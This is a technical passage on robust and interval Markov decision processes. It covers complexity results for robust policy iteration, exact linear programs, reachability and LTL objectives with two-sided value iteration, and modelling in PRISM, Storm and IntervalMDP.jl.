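There is little experimental evidence on which method is faster. Suilen and Pérez, in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, found robust policy iteration more efficient than the standard fixed-point iteration, but only for computing bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an MDP behave. They proved that such a metric is the robust value of a specially built model, so the standard method amounts to value iteration on that model. The model's inner problem is a small linear program,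 which makes each update slow, so reducing the number of updates saves more time. In an interval MDP the greedy procedure makes updates fast, so the result may not carry over.

*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how fast policy iteration itself converges. The large speedups over value iteration that Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann reported came partly from a faster inner solver. For a large interval model, timing both policy iteration and value iteration is safest.

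### Why the usual linear program fails

An ordinary discounted MDP can also be solved as a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear function of some unknowns under linear constraints. The unknowns are the state values v(s):

minimize Σₛ v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) for every s and a,

where r(s, a) is the average immediate reward. Any v that satisfies the constraints is at least the optimal value in every state. The optimal value satisfies them too, so it is the solution. For the nominal robot, the constraints at J and D are v(J) ≥ 0.90 + 0.0475 v(D), v(J) ≥ 0.95 v(D) and v(D) ≥ 0.70 + 0.19 v(J). The smallest solution is 0.942 and 0.879, the nominal value of "always short".

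In the robust version, v(s) must be at least the minimum over nature's distributions. A number is at least the minimum of a set when it is at least as large as some member, so the program has to select a suitable distribution, and the probabilities become unknowns. At D the constraint becomes

v(D) ≥ p(G) + 0.95 · p(J) · v(J),

which multiplies an unknown probability by an unknown value and so is no longer linear.

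Rewriting the constraint without p doesn't make it linear. Suppose an action has no reward and leads to y or z with probabilities that nature can choose freely, and γ = 0.9. The constraint is then v(s) ≥ 0.9 · min(v(y), v(z)). It allows v(s) = 0 when y and z have values 0 and 10, and also when they have values 10 and 0. The average of these two points has v(s) = 0 and v(y) = v(z) = 5, which violates the constraint because v(s) must then be at least 4.5. The feasible region of a linear program contains the average of any two of its points, so no linear constraints on v alone describe this region. If the program instead imposed the inequality for every p in the set, all constraints would be linear, but v(s) would have to be at least the maximum over p, and the program would compute the optimistic value.

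For a fixed policy the difficulty disappears. Suilen and Pérez maximize the sum of the values while requiring each v(s) to be at most its worst-case average. A number is at most the minimum of a set when it is at most every member, so each corner of the uncertainty set gives one linear constraint. There may be exponentially many corners, but linear-programming duality replaces them with a small number of constraints. Every minimization of this kind has a partner, its dual, which is a maximization problem with the same optimal value. For an interval set and next-state values wᵢ, the dual is

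max over λ of [ λ + Σᵢ lᵢ · max(0, wᵢ − λ) − Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, λ − wᵢ) ].

Adding a few unknowns makes this linear. The best λ is the value of the next state at which the greedy procedure runs out of probability. At D, under the policy "always long", that state is J, whose discounted value is 0.740. The formula gives 0.740 + 0.65 × 0.260 − 0.12 × 0.740 = 0.820, the same worst-case value as before.

When a state has several actions, v(s) only has to be at most the worst-case value of one of them. Any of the actions can satisfy this condition, so the feasible region is again a union of separate pieces. Zhong and Ye note that one could combine separate evaluation programs for all deterministic policies, but the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

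### Games and the first strongly polynomial bound

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time is at most a polynomial in the number of bits in the input. It is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, whatever those numbers are, and the intermediate numbers don't become too long. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration for ordinary MDPs is strongly polynomial when γ is fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended this result in 2013 to turn-based stochastic games, in which each state belongs to one of two players, who chooses the action there, and the next state is random.

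A robust MDP with polytopic uncertainty sets becomes such a game when nature's moves are the corners of those sets, as in the earlier translation of robust POMDPs. To turn such a game into a robust MDP, Zhong and Ye keep the planner's states unchanged and give each of the opponent's states a single action, whose uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the opponent's options.

In 2021, Behzadian and coauthors claimed without proof that the theorem on games gives a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs with L∞ sets, which allow the same error in every probability. In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues explained why this does not follow. The only known translation into games covers (s,a)-rectangular sets but not s-rectangular ones. Even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, the game needs one move for every corner of the uncertainty set, and there can be exponentially many corners. If an action has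 ten equally likely next states and each probability may be off by the same small amount, the corners are the distributions that raise five probabilities and lower the other five by that amount, so there are 252 corners. With 30 next states, there are about 155 million.

They then proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets at a fixed discount factor. The hard part was nature's loop, where the proof tracks the effect of the transfers of probability that separate nature's current choice from its best one. This effect shrinks from round to round, so it can't keep the same order of magnitude for long. A combinatorial lemma limits how many orders of magnitude are possible. It takes all the sums formed by adding some members of a finite set of real numbers and subtracting others, and bounds the number of positions their leading binary digit can have.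 For example, 1, 10 and 100 give 13 different positive sums, but these all lie between 1 and 2, 8 and 16, or 64 and 128, so the leading digit has only three possible positions.

Shortly after they proved their theorem about these sums, Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently proved a stronger version. The weaker theorem was enough for the result on robust MDPs, but the paper includes both.

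### Polyhedral sets and other distances

In April, Suilen and Pérez studied uncertainty sets described by any list of linear inequalities, the kind that White and Eldeib had used. Their linear program evaluates a policy in polynomial time, so a proposed policy is a short proof that the robust value reaches a given threshold, which puts the threshold question in NP. They also showed that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. It was not known to be strongly polynomial, because each round solves linear programs, for which no strongly polynomial algorithm was known.

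For s-rectangular polytopes, they proved only that the question is in PSPACE, meaning that it can be decided with a polynomial amount of memory. The obstacle is that randomized policies can't be checked with the same linear program. Without any rectangularity, even finding a policy's worst case is NP-hard.

In May, Asadi and colleagues separated the planner's loop from nature's and proved that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds in the planner's loop is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. This holds for any compact uncertainty set, so the remaining question is how quickly one can solve the robust Markov chain in each round.

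They showed that for L1 and L∞ sets, nature's loop takes at most about n³ log² n rounds when there are n states. The January bound was about n⁴ log² n and covered only L∞ sets. The new proof compares cumulative probabilities to rule out whole regions of the uncertainty set instead of one corner at a time.

Other distances make exact solutions much harder. An L2 ball limits the Euclidean distance between a distribution and its estimate. If the ball lies inside the set of valid distributions, nature can lower the expected next-state value by the radius times the Euclidean length of the vector of next-state values, after subtracting their unweighted mean from each. For next-state values 0, 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, the drop is 0.1 × √(2/3), or about 0.082. A single update can therefore produce an irrational number from rational inputs.

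With L2 uncertainty sets, comparing the robust value with a threshold can require deciding whether a sum of many square roots exceeds a given integer. This has been a well-known open problem in computational geometry since 1976, and when Asadi and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that it is even in NP. They proved that the threshold problem for robust Markov chains with L2 sets is at least as hard as this square-root problem, and that the same holds for Lp sets for every integer p above 1, with pth roots in place of square roots. This affects only exact solutions, since value iteration still approximates the robust value to any accuracy.

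### Why the number of policy updates is limited

Zhong and Ye extended the strongly polynomial bounds to general intervals in October, allowing every transition to have its own lower and upper bound. For the rest of this section, let S be the number of states and A the number of state-action pairs. They prove that robust policy iteration needs at most (A − S) · T updates, where T is the smallest whole number k ≥ 1 with

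γᵏ < (1 − γ)/2.

A model with 1,000 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies. A − S is 3,000, so the bound is 87,000 updates for γ = 0.9, where T is 29, and about 1.6 million for γ = 0.99, where T is 528.

The proof shows that the algorithm permanently discards at least one bad action in every T updates. Let V\*(s) be the robust value of state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the guaranteed value of taking action a once and then acting optimally. The gap

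g(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

is the loss from choosing a once. It is never negative, and in every state it is zero for at least one action. At most A − S state-action pairs therefore have a positive gap.

For a policy, let the error e be the largest difference between V\* and the policy's worst-case value at any state. It has three properties:

- An update multiplies e by at most γ. The new policy's worst-case values are at least those that one robust Bellman update would give, and such an update shrinks the error by this factor.
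- If the policy uses action a in state s, then e ≥ g(s, a). Even with the optimal values afterwards, that action can't guarantee more than Q\*(s, a).
- If G is the largest gap among the actions the policy uses, then e ≤ G/(1 − γ). The policy loses at most G at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most G + γG + γ²G + …, which equals G/(1 − γ).

Take a policy that is not optimal, and let (s, a) be the pair with the largest gap G among the actions it uses. The policy's error is at most G/(1 − γ). After T or more updates, the error is at most γᵀG/(1 − γ), which is less than G/2 by the definition of T. Any policy that uses a in s has an error of at least G, so the algorithm can never choose a in s again. After at most A − S blocks of T updates, no action with a positive gap is left, and the policy is optimal.

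In the robot's model, A = 5 and S = 4, because J is the only state with a choice of actions. Only "short" has a positive gap, 0.779 − 0.639 = 0.140. The error of "always short" is 0.142, just above this gap and far below the upper limit of 0.140/0.05 = 2.8. For γ = 0.95, the theorem's upper bound is 72 updates, but the algorithm needed one. The bound covers the worst possible model and is not an estimate of the usual running time.

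### Why nature's loop is short too

The same argument would not give a useful bound for nature's loop, because nature may have exponentially many corners to discard. Zhong and Ye use the fact that in an interval model with fixed rewards, nature's worst distribution depends only on how the next states rank by value. If the current values rank the states correctly, nature's next choice is exactly right. A ranking error matters only if the true values of the misranked states differ.

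Let Δ be the largest difference in true values between two states that the current values put in the wrong order. Δ is at most the current error in the values, and the error after the next round is at most γΔ/(1 − γ). Together, these bounds imply that Δ falls by more than half every T rounds.

Δ is also always a difference between two of the S true values. Zhong and Ye prove that the positive differences fall into at most 2S − 3 bands, each running from one power of two to the next. With 1,000 states, there are 499,500 pairs of values but at most 1,997 bands. Because Δ moves to a lower band at least once every T rounds, nature's loop ends after at most (2S − 3)T + 2 rounds.

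The two loops together need on the order of (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS) arithmetic operations for a fixed γ. The same bound applies to L1 balls, for which the bounds from May gave about A(S⁶ log² S + AS). For weighted L1 balls and for Wasserstein balls, which limit the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, the S⁴ term becomes S⁷ and the AS term is multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The method also works for turn-based stochastic games whose transition probabilities are uncertain in one of these ways.

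### One exact linear program

Zhong and Ye also overcame the linear-program obstacle by giving an exact program for the robust problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik had found convex formulations in 2025, but only for an approximation that adds an entropy term. Zhong and Ye's program contains a written-out copy of every round that policy iteration could need, rather than describing the robust value directly by the Bellman inequalities.

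Each copy has unknowns for the values of the current policy, the guaranteed value of each action and the next policy. The duality method from policy evaluation takes care of nature's minimization. To apply a constraint only to the chosen action, the program uses

v(s) ≤ t(s, a) + 2M(1 − π(s, a)),

where t(s, a) is the action's guaranteed value, π(s, a) is 1 if the policy chooses a and 0 if not, and M is a number larger than any possible value. For the chosen action the last term vanishes, and for the others it is so large that the constraint has no effect.

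The rounds must also happen in the right order, since the program must evaluate a policy before it can improve it correctly. Zhong and Ye therefore give each step its own objective and combine the objectives into one weighted sum. They weight each step so much more heavily than all later ones that no later gain can make up for an earlier loss. The solution contains the robust value and all optimal stationary policies, including randomized ones.

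For a fixed discount factor, the size of this program is polynomial but large. With γ = 0.95, the robot's four states require 361 copies and 1,804 objectives to combine, and the weight of the first objective is a large integer raised to the power 1,803. Policy iteration solves the same problem with one switch. The program's value is theoretical, because any general result about linear programs now applies to these robust MDPs.

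No such program can exist for s-rectangular sets in general. In Zhong and Ye's counterexample, the planner chooses between actions a and b in a starting state, and γ = ½. Nature can send a to a state worth 0 and b to a state worth 2, or it can send a to the state worth 2 and b back to the start. It can also mix these options, but must choose without seeing the action. If x is the robust value of the start and z is the probability that the planner chooses a, the planner gets 1 − z against nature's first option and z + (1 − z)x/2 against its second. The best z makes these equal, so x = 2/(4 − x), which gives x = 2 − √2, about 0.586. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, so it can't produce this value.

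### The effect of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming

Intervals have a special structure that general polyhedral sets lack. Zhong and Ye show that solving robust MDPs with general polyhedral sets is at least as hard as linear programming, even with one state, one action and γ = ½. Suppose we want to minimize c · x over some polytope. The action always returns to the same state and earns an uncertain reward of c · x/2, where x can be any point in the polytope. The worst case is the x with the lowest reward. Receiving that reward forever with γ = ½ is worth twice as much, so the state's robust value is the minimum of c · x. In October, a strongly polynomial algorithm for the whole class would therefore have solved the famous open problem of whether linear programming has one.

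The following month, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, according to Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. Earlier polynomial methods, starting with Khachiyan's analysis of the ellipsoid method, may need more arithmetic operations when the coefficients have more digits.

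Together with Zhong and Ye's theorem, this implies that every (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with rational polyhedral uncertainty can be solved in strongly polynomial time at a fixed discount factor. Their exact linear program can be built in strongly polynomial time, and they note that a strongly polynomial algorithm for such programs would carry over to the robust MDPs. The conclusion is an inference from the two results, and neither source states it as a theorem. It also follows without the enormous program, by running robust policy iteration and solving the linear programs in each round with the new algorithm.

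The new algorithm changes little for plain interval MDPs, since Zhong and Ye had already given a strongly polynomial one. It helps with models that intervals alone can't describe, such as those whose uncertainty set is the intersection of a box and an L1 ball, or whose rewards are linked to transition probabilities. Its speed in practice is a separate question.

### When the discount factor is part of the input

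All these bounds treat γ as a constant, but T grows quickly as γ approaches 1. Writing down γ = 1 − 2⁻²⁰ takes only a few dozen bits, yet T is about 15 million, and each further bit of precision roughly doubles it. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to T is therefore not polynomial when γ is part of the input. For ordinary MDPs, linear programming avoids this problem, although Zhong and Ye cite proofs that the standard version of policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds.

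Suilen and Pérez showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs with γ as an input would also solve parity games. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph forever. Every vertex has a number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. A known reduction turns a parity game into a discounted game without chance. Suilen and Pérez then turn this into a robust MDP by letting nature choose freely among the possible next states after each action.

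When they wrote, the best algorithms for parity games took quasipolynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. Zhong and Ye similarly proved that a polynomial-size exact linear program would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games if it worked for every γ and could be built and used in polynomial time. They presented this as a reason to expect that finding such a program would be difficult.

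That reason no longer holds. By early October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) included quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games, which are more general than parity games. In late November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Parity games reduce to these games, so they too can be solved in polynomial time.

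For robust MDPs, the consequence depends on how the uncertainty sets are specified. If they are given as lists of corners, the translation into a stochastic game has polynomial size, and a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at every step can represent the discounting. The new algorithm should then run in polynomial time even with γ as an input. The same applies to interval MDPs with a fixed bound on the number of next states per action, because this also bounds the number of corners per action. Without such a bound, the translation does not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

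## Reaching a goal and meeting temporal-logic requirements

Most of the running-time and convergence results so far assume discounted rewards, but discounting doesn't suit the delivery robot's task, which is to reach G, whether early or late. Many safety requirements also concern the probability that an event ever occurs. Robust value iteration handles such objectives with the same greedy inner step and γ = 1. However, the update is then no longer a contraction, so it may have several fixed points, and the robust value can jump when a lower bound drops to exactly zero.

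### Targets, hazards and costs

The basic objective is reachability, the probability of ever entering a target state. "Avoid until reach" also requires the system not to enter certain other states first. A planner can solve it as a reachability problem by treating the forbidden states as dead ends with value 0. For example, if the robot must reach G without using the detour, D gets the value 0. "Long" is then useless, and "short" guarantees a success probability of 0.60.

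Another common objective is the expected reward or cost until the system reaches a target. This objective must also assign a value to runs that never reach the target. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish three conventions, which set this value to infinity, zero, or whatever the run has accumulated. Under the first, the robot's expected number of moves to G is infinite for every policy, because every policy leaves some chance of ending up in X.

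A more useful cost is the number of moves until the robot ends in G or X. If it always chooses "long", nature maximizes the expected number of moves by giving J its upper-bound probability of 0.25 at D, and the result is 2/0.75, or about 2.67. To minimize the chance of success, nature gave J only 0.23. The worst model therefore depends on the objective, and a planner who wants guarantees on both success and duration has to compute them separately.

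### When a lower bound is zero

Suppose the robot is waiting for a lift. At each step it stays where it is with a probability in [0.9, 1], and otherwise it reaches its goal. Nature can choose 1, which makes the robot wait forever, so the robust value is 0. If the upper bound on staying is 0.999999 instead, the robot has at least a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step, so with unlimited time it leaves with probability 1 and the robust value is 1. With discounting, the two models have almost the same value. For γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the value is 0 in the first model and about 0.00002 in the second.

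If the probability of leaving is positive and fixed, the robot is certain to leave eventually. Under dynamic uncertainty, a positive probability at every step doesn't guarantee this. Nature could choose 0.01 at the first step, 0.001 at the second and so on, which would give the robot only about a 1.1 percent chance of ever leaving. The earlier result that static and dynamic uncertainty agree doesn't apply here, because the set of positive probabilities has no smallest member. The two kinds of uncertainty agree again if the probability has a positive lower bound.

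Many methods therefore assume that nature cannot remove a transition, so all distributions in an uncertainty set allow the same next states. Suilen and colleagues call this assumption graph preservation, Meggendorfer and colleagues call it the Constant-Support Assumption, and Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP that satisfies it stable. In such a model, every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of zero. The modeller should tighten the intervals before checking this. If the robot stays with probability in [0.9, 0.99] and reaches the goal with probability in [0, 0.1], the second interval tightens to [0.01, 0.1] because the two probabilities sum to 1, and the model is stable.

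Bahmani and colleagues say that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. This is true of the point estimates, but some confidence intervals start at zero. For the corridor's transition to X, for instance, Hoeffding's interval starts at zero, while the Clopper-Pearson interval starts just above it. Brorholt and colleagues replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which assumes that the transition is possible in the real system. In the lift example, even the smallest positive lower bound on the probability of leaving raises the guarantee from 0 to 1.

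Other methods allow zero lower bounds. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, find the states from which the planner can guarantee reaching a target with probability 1. Their algorithm repeatedly checks whether some action enters a set of states B at the next step with positive probability, whatever nature chooses. In an interval model, the lowest probability that nature can give B is

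max( sum of the lower bounds in B, 1 − sum of the upper bounds outside B ).

The algorithm starts with B as the target and keeps adding states that have such an action. From any state never added, nature can keep the system away from the target forever. The algorithm removes these states, along with those from which nature can force a positive chance of entering them, and repeats the search on the smaller model. When there is nothing more to remove, the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every remaining state. The procedure takes polynomial time.

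With curved uncertainty sets, nature may have no optimal choice. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, a system moves to the goal with probability p and to a trap with probability p², and otherwise stays put. For positive p, it reaches the goal with probability 1/(1 + p). If nature chooses p to maximize this probability, it can get arbitrarily close to 1 by making p small, but at p = 0 the probability drops to 0. Interval models avoid this problem because their uncertainty sets have finitely many corners, one of which is always optimal.

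### Bounding the answer from both sides

When value iteration starts from zero, its values approach the robust reachability probability from below, but it's hard to know when to stop. The stopping rule for discounted rewards doesn't help, because its error bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

If a state leads to the goal with probability 0.00005, to a trap with probability 0.00005, and otherwise stays put, its true chance of success is one half. Value iteration starting from zero gives it a value of 0.00005 after one update. A program that stops when no value has changed by more than 0.0001 would stop there and report that success is almost impossible. Baier, Klein and colleagues warn in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that value iteration can give unreliable results even for ordinary MDPs.

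The remedy is to run a second sequence that starts too high and comes down. For the robot, the upper values start at 1 everywhere except X, where they are 0. Nature's greedy step uses the lower values for one sequence and the upper values for the other. The bounds on the robust value of J are:

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6500 | 0.8800 |
| 4 | 0.7995 | 0.8524 |
| 6 | 0.8339 | 0.8461 |
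| 10 | 0.8436 | 0.8443 |

The planner can stop at any time and knows that the error is at most the difference between the two bounds.

Suppose the robot has a third action at J, "wait", which keeps it there. Waiting can't improve its chances, so the robust value remains 0.844. But the upper value of J starts at 1, and "wait" always has the same value as J, so the upper value stays at 1 forever. The lower sequence doesn't have this problem because it starts at zero, so waiting initially has no value.

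An end component is a set of states in which the planner can stay forever while still being able to get from any of them to any other. J with the action "wait" is the smallest example. If nature can't remove transitions, all states in an end component have the same reachability value, since the planner can move to whichever has the best exit. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore merge each end component into a single state and delete the actions that only move around inside it. The upper values converge to the right answer in this smaller model. The same idea works for total rewards, where only components with no reward cause problems.

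Merging a component's states is no longer valid if nature can remove transitions, because nature might then confine the system to one part of the component, and the states could have different values. For polytopic uncertainty sets, Meggendorfer and colleagues give another method with guaranteed bounds for maximizing total reward and for shortest-path problems. For minimizing total reward, their method may need to list exponentially many combinations of possible next states, though they conjecture that this is avoidable.

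The guarantee need not take much more computation. On four interval models with 20,736 to 217,155 states, a prototype computed both bounds to within 10⁻⁶ in 52 to 88 seconds, while PRISM took 25 to 111 seconds to compute one sequence without a guarantee. The two programs' answers agreed, so PRISM's stopping rule worked on these models.

### From a formula to a reachability problem

Requirements about the order or repetition of events need a richer language. Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. (The operator G has nothing to do with the robot's state G.) Suppose the robot has to collect a parcel on the detour before going to its goal. The requirement is

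F ( detour ∧ F goal ).

The best action at J may now depend on whether the robot already has the parcel. An automaton can track this with three memory states: no parcel yet, parcel collected, and parcel delivered. The planner pairs every state of the model with every memory state to form a new model, called the product, in which the requirement is to reach "delivered". In the nominal model, the best policy chooses "long" before collecting the parcel and "short" afterwards, with a success probability of 0.889. With the intervals, "long" is best both before and after collection, and guarantees a success probability of at least 0.844.

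Some requirements can't be settled after a finite number of steps. The formula G F goal, for instance, requires the system to visit the goal infinitely often. A Büchi automaton checks such formulas by accepting runs that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The requirements that Büchi automata can check are called ω-regular, and they include everything expressible in LTL.

In September 2026, Bahmani and colleagues published a procedure for checking ω-regular requirements on stable interval MDPs:

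1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton and build the product. The automaton may leave some of its moves open for the planner to choose, but it must be "good for MDPs", which means that these choices don't lower the best achievable probability of acceptance.
2. Find the end components in which the planner can stay forever and keep visiting accepting states. Merge them into a single target.
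3. Find the winning region, from which the planner can reach the target with probability 1, and the losing region, from which it can't reach the target at all. Because the model is stable, this step depends only on which transitions exist.
4. Fix the values at 1 in the winning region and 0 in the losing region. Everywhere else, start the lower values at 0 and the upper values at 1, and update both until no upper value exceeds its lower value.

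Other end components can still stall the upper values. In one example from Bahmani and colleagues, an upper value stays at 1 while the lower value settles at 0.1. To force the upper values down, they multiply every updated upper value by a factor α slightly below 1 instead of merging these components.

This guarantees that the procedure stops, but the upper values then approach a discounted value that can be much lower than the true probability, so they are no longer upper bounds on it. For example, for the state that leads to the goal and the trap with probability 0.00005 each, with α = 0.99, the upper value falls below the lower one after 412 updates, and the procedure returns 0.02 when the true value is 0.5. The returned value is still a valid guarantee for the planner, and Bahmani and colleagues prove that it comes as close to the true value as desired if α is close enough to 1. But the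 theorem doesn't give a practical way to choose α for a given model. Merging the remaining end components would give valid bounds on both sides without α.

They also give an exact method that fixes one distribution for each state and action, solves the resulting ordinary MDP as a linear program, and uses the greedy step to find nature's worst distributions for the new values. It repeats this until the values stop falling. Rounding errors can make the method alternate between almost identical solutions, so the implementation stops as soon as the sum of the values fails to decrease.

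Both methods were tested on models of a drone, with up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and of a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. All the models were stable. Finding the winning and losing regions was quick compared with computing the values. One of the slowest requirements was F G reach ∧ G ¬deadlock, under which the system must stay in the target region from some point on and never deadlock. On a model with 1,600 states, the exact method settled after about five rounds, and the two-sided iteration approached the same value. It is unclear which method is faster, because the main text describes the exact method as sometimes slower, while the appendix reports it as faster on every benchmark.

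If the model isn't stable, maximizing the probability of reaching the winning region can give the wrong policy. In one example, the planner must keep visiting a certain state and has two actions there. Action b leads to the winning region with probability 1/3 and otherwise to failure. After action a, nature can return the system to the same state every time, so a may never lead to the winning region. But returning forever also meets the requirement, and always choosing a succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Without stability, the problem is a game against nature and needs a stricter kind of automaton, called good for games, whose open choices remain safe even when the opponent reacts to them.

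### Exact values without graph preservation

In August 2026, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues showed in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* how to compute exact values for ω-regular requirements even when nature can remove transitions. They write the requirement as a parity condition, which accepts a run if the largest number that recurs infinitely often is even. They allow any (s,a)-rectangular polytopes as uncertainty sets and prove that both the planner and nature have optimal stationary deterministic policies in the product.

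For a fixed policy, they compute the value in polynomial time. Nature's aim is to reach an end component in which it can keep the system forever and make the largest recurring number odd. The algorithm finds these components and then minimizes the probability of avoiding them, using a linear program based on expected visits. Let x(s) be the expected number of visits to state s and f(s, s′) the expected number of moves from s to s′. For an interval model, the constraints on nature are

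l(s, s′) · x(s) ≤ f(s, s′) ≤ u(s, s′) · x(s),

and the moves out of s must add up to x(s). The constraints are linear because f stands for the product of an unknown probability and an unknown number of visits. If the robot starts at J and always chooses "long", it visits D an average of 1/0.77 = 1.299 times in the worst case. Each visit leads to G with probability 0.65, so the total flow into G is again 0.844.

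A form of policy iteration with an extra check finds the best policy. Suppose a robot has to keep moving between two rooms, but its current policy is to stay in whichever room it is in. The policy's value is 0 in both rooms, so no change of action looks better when evaluated with these values. Yet always moving to the other room satisfies the requirement with certainty. When ordinary improvement fails, the algorithm therefore searches each group of equal-value states for a policy that satisfies the requirement with probability 1 as long as nature keeps the system in that group.

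Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP. Policy iteration uses polynomial memory but may need exponentially many rounds. The problem is also at least as hard as solving stochastic parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known in August. The November algorithm for stochastic games weakens this evidence of difficulty, because stochastic parity games can be translated in polynomial time into the games it solves. However, the sets of distributions allowed by the intervals can still have too many corners for that algorithm to be fast.

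In the experiments, the number of possible next states per action determined which approach was faster. In random models and inventory problems, this number grew with the size of the model. Translating these models into games exceeded the two-minute limit at a few hundred states, while the new method solved inventory models with about 1,200 states. On a grid world with at most three next states per action, the game approach was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

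### Average reward

A robot that makes deliveries all day has no final target, so a natural score is its long-run average reward per step. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* that plain value iteration had no known stopping rule for this objective, even in ordinary MDPs. They compute the best average within each maximal end component, then solve a reachability problem to decide which component to end up in. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend this approach to robust MDPs that satisfy the Constant-Support Assumption. But average reward ignores gains and losses that occur only finitely often. Blackwell optimality accounts for them by requiring a policy to be optimal for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while another gives nothing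 now and 0.1 at every later step. The second is better whenever γ is above 10/11, so it is Blackwell optimal.

### Checking the robot's model in PRISM

Written as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes, with intervals in place of probabilities, the robot's model looks like this:

```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 = J, 1 = D, 2 = G, 3 = X

  [short]   s=0 -> [0.60,0.95]:(s'=2) + [0.02,0.35]:(s'=3)
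                 + [0.02,0.10]:(s'=1);
  [long]    s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [proceed] s=1 -> [0.65,0.75]:(s'=2) + [0.15,0.25]:(s'=0)
                 + [0.08,0.12]:(s'=3);
  [end]     s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "detour" = s=1;
label "goal"   = s=2;
```

Each command gives an action's name, the state in which it is available and its possible results. The symbol s' stands for the next value of s, and "true" leaves s unchanged.

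A query about an interval MDP contains "max" or "min" twice. In the syntax of PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, the first refers to the planner's policy and the second to nature's choice of probabilities:

```
Pmaxmin=? [ F "goal" ]
Pmaxmax=? [ F "goal" ]
Pmaxmin=? [ !"detour" U "goal" ]
Pmaxmin=? [ F ("detour" & F "goal") ]
```

The calculations above give the answers 0.844, 0.977, 0.60 and 0.844. Pminmax is the right query for minimizing the probability of an accident against a hostile nature, because the worst case is then the highest probability. Pminmin gives the optimistic answer. PRISM also computes the expected reward accumulated until the system reaches a target or satisfies an LTL formula whose satisfaction a finite run can establish.

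PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial has a larger model in which wind may push a drone off course or hold it in place. Uncertainty about the wind grows towards one side of the grid. The model sets every lower bound to at least 0.0001, which keeps it stable. Without this minimum, nature could hold the drone in place forever at positions where the uncertainty is large enough, as in the lift example.

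Modellers often divide a system into modules that make some moves together. If both modules have intervals for such a joint move, PRISM treats the intervals as independent and multiplies them. Suppose one robot crosses the tiled hall from the earlier example while another climbs the dusty ramp. PRISM then computes the interval [0.64, 0.9025] for the probability that both succeed, although the true probability lies between 0.76 and 0.766 because both moves depend on the same floor wetness. Schnitzer and colleagues extended PRISM with their method for dependent parameters, which can tighten some such intervals before planning.

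### PRISM, Storm and IntervalMDP.jl

PRISM has supported interval models since version 4.8, released in July 2023. The current version, 4.11, came out on October 9, 2026. It added discounted rewards and a linear-programming method for ordinary MDPs, but none of its main announced changes concerns interval models.

Storm, another program for checking probabilistic models, added support for intervals later, in several steps. Version 1.9.0, announced in August 2024, introduced interval models and robust value iteration (Storm, 2024). Version 1.11.0, from September 2025, can read PRISM files that contain intervals (Storm, *Releases*). In March 2026, Storm announced verification of interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs without a choice of actions (Storm, 2026). In May, it added bounded model checking, which covers requirements with a limited number of steps, for both interval Markov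 chains and interval MDPs (Storm, 2026). Its Python package also gained exact intervals.

IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package by Mathiesen and colleagues, is designed for speed. By March 2026 it also supported factored models, which describe a large system as a product of smaller parts.

| | PRISM | Storm | IntervalMDP.jl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | PRISM's modelling language | PRISM files or Python | Julia or explicit lists of transitions |
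| Interval objectives | Reachability, LTL, reward until a target | Robust value iteration, step-bounded requirements | Reachability, discounted reward |
| Particular strength | Temporal logic and documentation | Related tools for parametric models | Parallel computation, including on graphics cards |

A tool's input format can matter more than the speed of its algorithm. IntervalMDP.jl was much faster than PRISM on the largest model in its developers' own tests. But when Meggendorfer and colleagues tried it on their four models, it ran out of memory while loading each one, probably because its input must list every transition. PRISM's language can describe many transitions in a few lines.

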